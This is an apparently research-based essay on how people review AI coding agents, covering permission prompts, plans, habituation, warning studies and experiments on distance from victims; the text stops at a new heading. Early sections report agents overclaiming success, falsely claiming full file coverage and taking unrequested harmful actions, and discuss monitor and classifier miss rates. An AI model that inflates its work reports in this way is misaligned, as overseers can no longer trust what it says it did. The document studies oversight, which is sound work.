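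Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. One researcher did the checking and another verified the results. They also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent changed code to repair a database and reported that the missing tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the repair routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent had edited the code, so a reviewer who checked only for the edit would have found the report accurate.

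*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on 12 different models reviewed sets of files and reported what they had covered. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 53%, did not mention the gap in 28%, and admitted it in only 20%. The files contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened everything. A reviewer who relies on such a claim may therefore overlook defects as well as unopened files.

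An agent's report of success is weak evidence that it succeeded. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of long programming projects, agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. If half of all steps pass, such a report should raise a reviewer's estimate of the chance that a step passed from 50% to only 58%. Reports of failure or partial completion are more reliable. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had agents build and improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of them claims of completion, and none of the 21 in which agents admitted failure or partial completion.

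### Full traces are too long to read

Defenders of summaries can reply that nobody will read the whole record, so a flawed summary is better than a complete log that people ignore. Participants' responses in the Magentic-UI studies support this. In the first study, nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, plans and screenshots were long-winded, repetitive or hard to understand. One said that if they didn't check a step immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". In the second study, participants ranked the original interface against the three summaries. On average, they liked the original least, but thought it was the best for checking answers because of its detail. In the third study, five people still found the amount to verify overwhelming, even with links and highlighting.

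Most of an agent's trace is useless to a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 records of web agents at work and found that only three of about 12 steps per task mattered for verifying the answer. The others were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

That is a good argument for showing less, but not for narrating the agent's method. The steps worth showing are those where the result could have gone wrong, and participants asked for several of these themselves. They praised the lists of assumptions, and wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and which other approaches it could have taken. One participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other two summaries conveyed unjustified confidence. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers least often, 47% of the time, when they were given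 arguments both for and against the answer.

Those steps are difficult to pick out automatically. Sun and colleagues tested whether AI monitors could find the decisions that users later objected to. Three monitors reading raw logs cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of cases for the shortest third of the logs, but in 42% for the longest third. Reorganising the logs helped, but it remained hard to tell sessions that needed a warning from those that didn't. With the reorganised logs, one monitor flagged 94% of the sessions that needed a warning, but also 84% of those that didn't. Another flagged only 16% of the sessions that didn't need a warning, but missed nearly half of those that did.

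## Why detailed prompts are also approved without reading

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, which usually show the exact command, but rejected 39% of plans, which describe many future actions in prose. This is the strongest evidence that more abstract descriptions do not always make people readier to approve.

Part of the gap between prompts and plans may arise because a plan contains many actions, and a user may reject it over any one of them. Suppose a user would object to 3% of an agent's actions, and a plan covers 16 actions. If the objections are independent, the chance that the user objects to at least one action in the plan is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. A user could therefore apply the same standard to both displays and still produce both of Anthropic's figures. The match is a coincidence, since real plans vary in length and objections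 cluster, but some gap would appear even if people read prompts and plans equally well.

Developers may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring a different software library or thinking of a better approach while reading. Sending the agent back to planning is a normal part of the conversation, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. Because dangerous requests are rare, the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how well people review them.

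Users' settings suggest that many had given up on reviewing commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. People presumably silence the most routine prompts, so the remaining ones should be more suspicious on average, but users still approved 97% of them.

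### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

Anthropic also directly measured the unsafe approval rate in an experiment. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, since only the text had changed.

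The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for the overlap imply these counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and only 5% of those it missed, so their judgement did not make up for its errors.

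The classifier's success suggests that missing facts don't explain most of the testers' approvals. According to Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. It also doesn't see the agent's explanations, in case the agent talks it into a bad decision. Anthropic has since given it some extra context, such as whether a code repository is public, but most of the dangerous commands probably contained enough evidence to justify a refusal.

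Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some testers may not have understood the commands, but that wouldn't explain the decline, because people don't lose their knowledge of shell commands during a session.

That fall comes from comparing different people, because each tester met only one dangerous command. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start or had tasks that generated more prompts. Tiredness and eagerness to finish a paid session could also have contributed.

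Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the safe prompts in the study, so it is unclear whether the testers became worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve. If they refused 3% of safe prompts throughout, their sensitivity, d′, fell from 0.93 to 0.24. If they refused 3% of safe prompts early on and 0.5% later, d′ stayed at 0.93, and the whole drop in refusals of dangerous prompts came from a greater willingness to approve.

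The experiment had no group that saw a summary or a consequence statement. It shows that the exact text of a command gives little protection by itself, but a vague summary might have given even less. The testers also had no code of their own to lose.

Anthropic published these results while arguing for a new default. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, and in October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. That doesn't make the tester study wrong, but the study compares the classifier with people who had stopped paying attention. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrote that auto mode is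 arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

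### How reading turns into clicking

Habituation to ordinary security dialogs was already well known when *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated earlier work on it. People could easily become habituated to an agent's approval prompts in the same way.

A new user reads the first command, works out that it is harmless and approves it, and nothing bad happens. After a few dozen prompts, the user has learned that reading almost never changes the answer, and starts checking only a fragment, such as the first word or a file name. Eventually the user clicks approve as soon as the box appears. A dangerous command arrives in the same box with the same buttons, so the user approves it too. The user often learns nothing from the mistake, because the damage appears later or affects somebody else.

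Skipping the text can even be a reasonable use of time. Let t be the time it takes to read a prompt, p the share of prompts that are dangerous, q the chance that a careful reader spots the danger, and L the loss when a dangerous action goes through, measured in time. Reading is worthwhile when:

p × q × L > t

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful reader catches 90% of the dangerous ones, and reading takes ten seconds, then L must exceed about three hours for reading to be worthwhile. That would make reading every prompt worthwhile to protect a company's customer database, but not a folder of scratch files. A user who has stopped reading can't tell which of these the next command will touch, so a habit formed on scratch files carries over to the database.

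Nobody has properly measured how quickly this happens with agents. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a June 2026 paper on when software should send an agent's action to a person, relies on a simulated fatigue curve and calls for a study that would fit the curve to real reviewers. Anthropic's 17% and 5% are two rough points on such a curve, but they don't show its shape between them or how much a night's rest would restore attention.

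### Consent boxes, phone permissions and browser warnings

People bring habits from other software to an agent's prompts. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent box on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, each of whom saw one version. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to agree, the opposite of what Böhme and Köpsell had expected from social psychology. Users accepted more often when the box looked more like a software licence agreement, the long legal text that most people click past to install a program. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of such agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one.

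The same carry-over could explain why Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before the agent's own prompts had much time to dull their attention.

Phone permissions show that getting people to read a prompt is only the first problem. When *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) was published, Android phones listed everything an app requested access to just before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory as they chose and installed apps. In both studies, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that the permissions existed.

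Felt and colleagues treated a warning as a series of steps. The user must notice it, understand it, believe it and care about it before it can change what they do, and a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed, so making people look at the list of permissions would have helped few of them. Similarly, if an agent's prompt forced a clinic manager to look at a shell command for ten seconds, the manager would pay attention to it but still not understand it.

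The evidence from browser warnings is more hopeful. People can heed a warning, though how often they do depends a great deal on the warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings during normal browsing. When warned about malicious software or fraudulent sites, users continued to the site between 9% and 23% of the time. When warned that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they continued 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

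How often warnings appeared was probably one reason for the difference between the browsers. Firefox remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated its warning on every visit, and Akhawe and Felt found that users who saw more warnings paid less attention to them. Firefox's identity warning also took three clicks to bypass, compared with one in Chrome. But extra clicks don't fully explain the difference, because Firefox users bypassed malware warnings less often than Chrome users did, even though it took one click in Firefox and two in Chrome.

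The reliability of a warning may matter more. Nearly all the malware and fraud warnings were correct, whereas a harmless but badly configured site could easily trigger an identity warning. Agents' permission prompts are worse still, because their appearance is almost no indication of danger. A browser warning at least means the browser has detected something suspicious, but Claude Code in Manual mode asks about an ordinary command in the same way as a disastrous one.

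Browser research also gives a reason to expect people to do better outside Anthropic's test environment. Two laboratory studies of earlier Firefox identity warnings found that 55% to 80% of participants clicked through, far above the 33% that Akhawe and Felt measured in real use. In one of the studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers had similar reasons to approve commands. Developers working on their own projects might well refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, though the size of the difference is unknown.

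### What practitioners say they read

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some said they look for one detail, with 32% checking which file the request names and 25% focusing on the command or title.

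These are self-reports, and they are probably flattering. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a smaller study of a new permission system, only three of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they click "Always Allow" just to dismiss the prompts. In the practitioner survey, a third admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent kept asking for similar permissions and "after that, I stopped caring".

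Practitioners save their attention for requests that look risky. In the survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Time pressure reduces this scrutiny. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

This triage is sensible as long as dangerous requests look dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and computer files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. One of the paper's examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but lets the agent run whatever the file contains. A user who skims prompts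 for the word "delete" will approve it.

Abstraction and habituation can therefore make each other worse. A clinic manager who has stopped reading most prompts may still notice the word "cancel" in `bulk-cancel`. "Clean up 40 stale appointments" leaves out the word that would have caught the manager's attention. Someone who read every request in full might ask what "stale" meant, so the milder wording should do the most harm among people who skim. No experiment has tested this combination.

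Quick approval isn't always careless. In the practitioner survey, 74% said they manually review the agent's changes, and several interviewees relaxed because the agent worked in a closed environment or they could restore an earlier version of the code. Checking afterwards is a reasonable substitute for reading the prompt when the agent edits a file, but it comes too late when the agent has sent an email or the clinic has given Ruth Keller's scanner slot to someone else.

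People can also miss errors when they check the result afterwards. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom described prompting, approving and asking for fixes without thinking about the content. One said that people know what result they want and ignore the commands the AI runs. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced errors. Participants readily identified the faulty work when a test visibly failed, but when the tests passed despite an error, they often missed it and remained confident. A user who approves commands freely, expecting the result to show any problems, may therefore miss those that aren't visible.

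### Plans keep some problems from arising

Plan review happens before the agent acts, so a good objection can prevent a whole series of bad actions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent that worked on live websites, in a study with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how much the user delegated and how closely the user stayed involved.

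Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies didn't help users as much with stopping or correcting such an action once it was visible. Across all four strategies, the choice of strategy more reliably affected whether users encountered a problem than whether they could deal with it.

This fits the high rejection rate for plans without implying that plans make people more vigilant. A user who changes a plan may steer the agent away from a problem they would have missed in a permission prompt. It also means that approving a plan gives users little reason to be less careful afterwards. Chen and colleagues conclude from their qualitative findings that intervention depended partly on whether users could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, and that keeping the right to intervene was not enough. A prompt that looks like the previous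 50 does little to help users recognise such a moment.

### What separates a plan from a prompt

Plans and permission prompts differ in at least four ways besides their level of abstraction, and each could explain part of the gap in Anthropic's figures.

The most obvious explanation is frequency. A plan may appear once in a task, while prompts can appear hundreds of times in a session. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports this explanation, but reducing the number of prompts doesn't reliably make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to decide on all 18 of an agent's actions approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group had a model handle the clearest cases and saw only ten prompts, including the same seven unrequested actions, of which they approved 46%. People who had written their own rules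 saw about 11 prompts on average and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, although they were asked only about the kinds of action they had set to "ask". Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few for habituation to matter much, so interrupting people less often could still help in longer use.

Users also have more at stake with a plan, because accepting a bad one can waste an afternoon, while a single bad command usually looks like a small setback. But those stakes are the user's own. A clinic manager might reject a plan because it would take too long or text patients at the wrong time of day, and never consider that a reminder could go to a disconnected number. Users could therefore reject 39% of plans and still miss nearly all the harm to other people.

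Plans are also easier to read than permission prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less useful information than the other common displays. Richer displays, such as plans and side-by-side views of file changes, are used for other kinds of approval. Calling a permission prompt "detailed" is therefore a little misleading, because it gives details of the command but not its consequences.

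Finally, a plan is in the same terms as the user's goal, so a developer who asked for a faster login page can compare the two. To compare a single command with that goal, the developer has to know why the agent needs the command and what will come next. In the practitioner survey, 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, but reviewers can judge this only if they can see how the request relates to the task.

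No study has varied these four features one at a time. Hossain and colleagues come closest for readability, comparing two screens that organise the same facts differently, but every screen asks about a single action. The comparisons of permission rules and of supervision strategies changed several features at once. A more informative experiment would present 16 commands either as 16 prompts or as one list, with half of each group seeing the raw commands and half seeing plain descriptions. If people caught more harmful commands in a raw list than in 16 raw prompts, being asked less often would be a good explanation. If they improved only with plain descriptions, companies could drastically cut the number of prompts and still have reviewers approve commands they don't understand.

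## Does distance from the victim make harm easier?

A clinic manager could understand that 40 people are about to lose their appointments and still approve the request too readily because the manager has never seen or heard any of them. Hurting someone feels bad, and that feeling holds people back. If distance weakens the feeling, a manager at a screen may mind the harm less than someone sitting next to Ruth Keller would, even if both know the same facts.

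In terms of the approval threshold, distance would make the loss L feel smaller without changing p, the chance that the action is bad. To isolate this effect, an experiment would need to vary how near the victim seems while keeping the facts the same. Few experiments do this, because people who are closer to a victim usually also learn more about what is happening to the victim.

### Milgram's four distances

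Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on this question, mostly at Yale University, between August 1961 and May 1962. He told each participant, the "teacher", that the study was about punishment and memory. The teacher had to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock for each wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. An experimenter urged hesitant teachers to go on.

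Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against Milgram's handwritten data sheets. Four of his conditions differed mainly in how close the teacher was to the learner:

| Where the learner was | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| In the next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
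| In the same room, with the teacher holding his hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Most of the drop came when the learner moved into the teacher's room. Hearing him cry out through a wall made almost no difference. Complete silence may have mattered more, since Scientific American describes a pilot experiment in which the learner gave no feedback and almost every teacher went to 450 volts. With only 40 people per condition, each rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the gap between 40% and 30% could easily be due to chance.

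Haslam and colleagues also pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants. Teachers who were closer to the learner obeyed less, even after allowing for 13 other features of the conditions, such as group pressure and how directive the experimenter was. Personal closeness also reduced obedience, and only 3 of 20 teachers went to the end when the learner was a friend or relative.

### Moral disengagement

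The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually behave decently because they would condemn themselves if they didn't. He used the term moral disengagement for the ways ordinary people avoid that self-condemnation when they do harm, while keeping their moral standards. They may justify the act by a worthy purpose, give it a mild name, or compare it with something worse. They may put the responsibility on an authority or spread it across a group. They may also ignore the effects, or see the victim as less than fully human or as deserving what happens.

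An approval screen can supply many of these excuses for the manager. It uses the mild name "clean up" for the cancellations, leaves out their effects, and shows Keller only as the number 48112. The manager can also hold the agent responsible, since it proposed the cancellations.

*The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016) lists Milgram and Bandura among those who argued that physical distance makes moral disengagement easier, but notes that few researchers had systematically studied how perspective affects moral decisions. Bandura's account covers so many psychological mechanisms that it could explain almost any increase in harm. If people do more harm from another room, we can't tell from that alone whether they cared less about the victim, felt less responsible or thought less about the effects.

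### Doubts about Milgram, and two later versions

Milgram's experiments are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that tape recordings show the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prompts. Scholars also disagree about whether "obedience" is the right word for what participants did. Milgram ran his conditions at different times, so something other than distance may have changed between them.

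Disbelief makes the effect of distance hard to interpret. A teacher who hears shouting through a wall may suspect a recording more readily than a teacher who sees a man writhing in the next chair. Teachers in the same room may have stopped earlier because they were more convinced that the shocks were real, even if they felt no more pity.

In 2024 the psychologists Dolinski and Grzyb published a version that dealt with the problem of timing. They randomly assigned 160 people to four room arrangements, with the learner and the experimenter each either in the participant's room or elsewhere. For ethical reasons they stopped at the tenth button, marked 150 volts. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 57 of 80 people (71%) pressed all ten buttons with the learner in the room, and 70 of 80 (88%) did so with the learner elsewhere. Chance alone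 would produce a difference this large in about one in a hundred such experiments.

The experimenter's presence had the opposite effect. With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 people obeyed fully, compared with 59 of 80 without. (These add up to 128 obedient people, one more than the counts for the learner, so one figure must be slightly off.) Dolinski and Grzyb argue that participants had to let down either the learner or the experimenter, and tended to spare whoever was nearby. If so, a reviewer's distance from the person asking for the work matters as well as the distance from the victim. For example, the clinic manager may have an impatient boss down the corridor, while Keller is out of sight.

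In the version of Milgram's obedience experiment closest to a reviewer's situation, some participants received the victim's answers only as text. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, had 34 people give "shocks" to a computer-generated woman in virtual reality. All of them knew she wasn't real. Of these, 23 could see and hear her, and she protested and asked to stop. The other 11 met her for a few seconds and then received only her text answers.

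All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks, compared with 17 of the 23 who could see and hear the victim. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven. The groups' feelings differed more clearly, with 12 of the 23 saying they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. People who saw the victim also sweated more around the time of each shock, and their heart rates rose during the session. Two of them tried to help her by stressing the correct answers as they read out the options.

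The text group received no protests, so Slater and colleagues changed both the medium and the information. An approval screen does the same if it leaves out both Keller's face and the fact that she will miss her scan. A third group that read the protests as text would have shown which change mattered.

### Killing ladybugs by remote control

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, wanted to know whether remote technology makes killing easier. He told CSUN Today that he and his colleagues chose ladybugs as victims "because everyone likes ladybugs" (*It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance*, 2017).

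Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the procedure. The researchers told 317 students that they were testing a machine that ground up insects. Each student got ten ladybugs in clear capsules and had to kill at least two, but could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine. Others worked it from another room, watching and listening by video link. The machine was fake, and no ladybugs died.

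The students in another room killed more than those beside the machine, but it made no significant difference whether the remote students thought the machine was in California or across the country in Virginia. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. The screen could also explain the higher killing, since every remote student watched a video, while those beside the machine could see the capsules directly and hear the grinder.

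*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026), which Rutchick also worked on, repeated the experiment without the story about Virginia. Of the 215 students who began the task, ten didn't believe they were killing anything, which left 100 beside the machine and 105 in another room.

| | Same room | Another room | Difference in standard deviations (d) | 95% interval |
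|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybugs killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 | 0.18 | −0.09 to 0.46 |
| Negative feelings, from 1 to 9 | 5.91 | 5.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.70 |

The remote students felt less bad about the killing, but they didn't kill significantly more. The experiment could have missed a small effect of distance on killing, because the researchers planned for a sample that could reliably detect a difference of about 0.40. If the true difference is 0.18, an experiment would need about 970 people to have an 80% chance of finding it.

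The simplest reading of the two ladybug experiments is that remoteness has a modest effect on both feelings and behaviour, and that each experiment was too small to detect both effects. The differences in killing and in feelings each went in the same direction in both experiments, and when Katz and colleagues combined the data, they found no significant disagreement between the experiments. The results don't support the conclusion that distance changes feelings but not behaviour, since the 2017 experiment found a significant difference in killing but not in feelings.

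### Do dulled feelings cause more killing?

Katz and colleagues also tried to find out whether the weaker feelings led people to kill more. They used a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through some other variable and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form it fits two equations:

negative feeling = constant + a × remote

ladybugs killed = constant + b × negative feeling + c′ × remote

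Being in another room (remote = 1) lowered students' negative feeling by 0.85 points compared with the rest (remote = 0), so a is −0.85. Each extra point of negative feeling went with 0.71 fewer ladybugs killed, so b is −0.71. The indirect effect, a × b, is about 0.6 more ladybugs killed, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 1.03. The total difference between the groups was 0.59, so the direct effect, c′, is roughly zero. Taken at face value, these results mean that being in another room made students kill more entirely by dulling their negative feelings.

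But the researchers randomly assigned only the room, so *a* estimates a causal effect, while *b* is only a correlation between how students felt and how many ladybugs they killed. A squeamish student will probably feel worse and kill fewer in either room. Enough squeamish students would make *b* negative even if feeling worse never stopped anyone from killing.

If remoteness dulled feelings but had no effect on killing, the analysis would still find a negative a (the effect of remoteness on feelings) and a negative b (the link between feelings and killing), and their product would be a positive "indirect effect". A direct effect of about −0.6 would cancel it. Only the total difference in killing could reveal the mistake, and the observed total of 0.59 is compatible with zero.

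Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear whether the students' feelings came before the killing or resulted from it. Students rated their feelings after they had finished, so the killing could have shaped the ratings. Someone who has just killed ten ladybugs has a reason to say that it wasn't upsetting. One of the three questions asked how enjoyable the task was, and a student who enjoyed working the machine would naturally have carried on for longer.

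They also tested why remoteness dulled feelings, and the best candidate explanation was how distant the students felt. This is less informative than it sounds, because the two questions about distance were how remote the machine seemed and how near the insects felt, which is almost the same as asking which room the students were in. The groups didn't differ significantly in how vivid the task seemed, how worthwhile they thought it was, or how much they focused on the big picture. Construal-level theory, which links distance to abstract thinking, would predict differences on these measures.

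To show that feelings restrain killing, researchers would have to vary the students' feelings while keeping everyone in the same room. For example, they could give half the students ladybugs with names, although a name might change more than feelings.

### Faces on a screen

Other experiments have used human victims, or at least people who stood to lose something. Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015), in *Making Decisions From a Distance*, asked people to give medical advice, either across a table or by video call, to a young woman who was working for the researchers. One question was whether she should add a drug with an 85% chance of giving her two more symptom-free years and a 15% chance of taking two away. The other was whether she should choose a very painful treatment that almost always worked or a painless one after which the problem came back 20–25% of the time.

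Video made no overall difference to the advice, but it did change the advice of participants who defined themselves mainly through their relationships with others. In this group, 100% of those advising by video recommended the risky drug, compared with 66% face to face, and 91% recommended the painful treatment, compared with 44% face to face. They also reported less feeling for the woman over video. Among participants who defined themselves more by their own qualities, neither recommendation differed significantly between video and face to face.

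This evidence is fragile. Lee and colleagues excluded 28 of their 74 participants for suspecting the woman was an actor or failing an attention check. Splitting the remaining 46 by medium and personality leaves about a dozen in each group. Ratings of how human the woman seemed didn't change. Participants on video said they had put more effort into the decision, so they weren't being careless.

It's also unclear whether the advice got worse. On average the risky drug adds 1.4 years without symptoms (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2), and many doctors would prefer a painful cure to a one-in-four chance of going through it all again. Sympathy may have led people at the table to spare the woman pain now, even though it meant more illness later. A reviewer who pictures a patient's disappointment could likewise refuse a cancellation that would leave the patient better off.

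*Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to changing only how the other person appeared. Participants decided how to split $2 of real money between themselves and a partner who had no say. A filter turned some partners' faces into a coarse grid of coloured tiles but didn't change what the money was worth to them.

In all three experiments, people gave less to partners with blurred faces. The average reduction was 14 cents when each participant saw only blurred or only clear photographs, 29 cents when they saw both kinds, and 17 cents after a 30-second video call. Seeing both kinds may have revealed the experiment's purpose, so 14 cents is probably the safest figure for photographs. This result is the strongest evidence here that hiding a person can change a choice when the stakes stay the same.

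The effect was inconsistent in a second game, where participants had no money of their own to gain and divided $2 between the partner and the World Food Programme. Blurring the partner's face made no difference in the first experiment, raised donations to the charity in the second and lowered them in the third. Köbis and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. This matters for agents because a reviewer often has to weigh one person against another, as with the clinic's 40 slots, which would go to other patients who are just as invisible to the reviewer as Keller.

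According to Young's *The Medusa Effect* (2021), the original researchers argued that people in pictures would receive more or less ethical consideration "depending on the level of abstraction." They called this the Medusa effect, after the monster who could be safely viewed only in a reflection. A larger test found that adding a layer of representation changes how people see someone much more than how they treat them.

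*The Medusa effect* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated two of the original experiments with 1,387 people in Japan. In the first, participants looked at scenes such as a person holding a portrait of somebody else. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated the person in the portrait lower than the person holding it for seeming real (6.07 against 8.64), for the ability to act (4.88 against 6.89) and for the ability to feel (5.55 against 6.33). In the second, other participants had 1,000 yen to share with one of two women in a photograph. They gave an average of 489 yen to the woman holding a portrait and 474 yen to the woman in the portrait. The difference was real but tiny (d = 0.09), a quarter of the size the original researchers found.

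### Shooting from above

Petras and colleagues used scalp electrodes to test whether distance from a target affects brain activity. Thirty people watched soldiers and civilians appear in a virtual desert, sometimes from two metres away at ground level and sometimes from high above. Half had to shoot the soldiers and spare the civilians. The other half only had to press a button when they spotted a soldier.

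Among the shooters, the close view produced signs of greater attention and arousal just before a figure appeared and about 150 milliseconds afterwards. People who only spotted soldiers showed no reliable difference between the views. But Petras and colleagues had mainly planned to measure inner conflict using a signal that peaks a little later, and that signal didn't show the pattern they had predicted.

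Distance didn't affect what participants did. Shooters took 546 milliseconds to fire from close up and 552 from above, and everyone made mistakes on fewer than 4% of trials. These results are weak evidence about whether distance makes people more willing to kill, because nobody could spare a soldier without getting the task wrong. Unlike the other group, the shooters also heard a gunshot and watched each target fall. They may have been more alert at close range because the scene was more dramatic, without feeling any moral conflict.

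### What this means for someone reading a prompt

On balance, distance changes people's feelings more reliably than their choices, though the blurred faces and the first ladybug experiment are exceptions. This may be partly because laboratory participants rarely refuse instructions. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* mentions that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed in one researcher's studies of coercive orders, some of which involved real electric shocks. When nearly everyone complies, even a strong change in feeling can have little visible effect on behavior. Reviewers at work may be freer to refuse, in which case these experiments would understate distance's effect on their decisions.

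A bigger problem is that almost all of these experiments compare a victim who is present, or at least visible, with one who is further away. A reviewer is far from the victim under every display, so the useful comparison is between one kind of text and another. The few comparisons between different degrees of remoteness are discouraging. Milgram's teachers were just as obedient when they could hear the learner through the wall, and students didn't kill more ladybugs when they thought the insects were thousands of miles away. A consequence statement might therefore restore very little of the aversion people feel in person. The blurred faces are a reason to think a photograph could do more, but reviewers who see one on a screen 50 times a day may soon stop responding to it.

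In all of these tasks, the participants carried out the harm or made the choice themselves, whereas a reviewer decides whether to approve an action that an agent has proposed. The participants also knew who would suffer and how. The clinic manager has to discover that there is a victim at all, and can't feel sorry for Keller without knowing about her scan. Distance can only matter once a reviewer has seen from the display that someone will be harmed, so it can't explain approvals by people who never noticed any harm.

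These experiments also can't show whether distance makes reviewers worse at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones. Testing that would require both kinds of request, and most tasks had only one kind of victim and one kind of harm. If distance only shifts the cut-off for approval, reviewers will approve more of both.

The ladybug figures allow a rough estimate of how large the effect could be. Ana, the invented reviewer from earlier, approves 20% of harmful requests and 95% of acceptable ones. If distance moved her cut-off by 0.18 standard deviations, the difference in killing that Katz and colleagues measured, she would approve about 25% of the harmful requests and 97% of the acceptable ones. At the two ends of their interval, she would approve 18% or 35% of the harmful ones. A result from crushing insects may not apply to cancelling appointments, and even if it does, distance could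 make Ana anywhere from slightly stricter to much more permissive.

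## Do abstract thinking and statistics numb people to harm?

Two psychological theories suggest that a dashboard could leave reviewers indifferent even to harm they know about. According to construal-level theory, people think abstractly about remote events, so they keep the goal in mind and lose sight of the details. According to the theory of psychic numbing, numbers don't stir the feelings that one suffering person does. When researchers repeated many of the experiments behind these theories, most of the effects shrank or disappeared.

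### Goals and details

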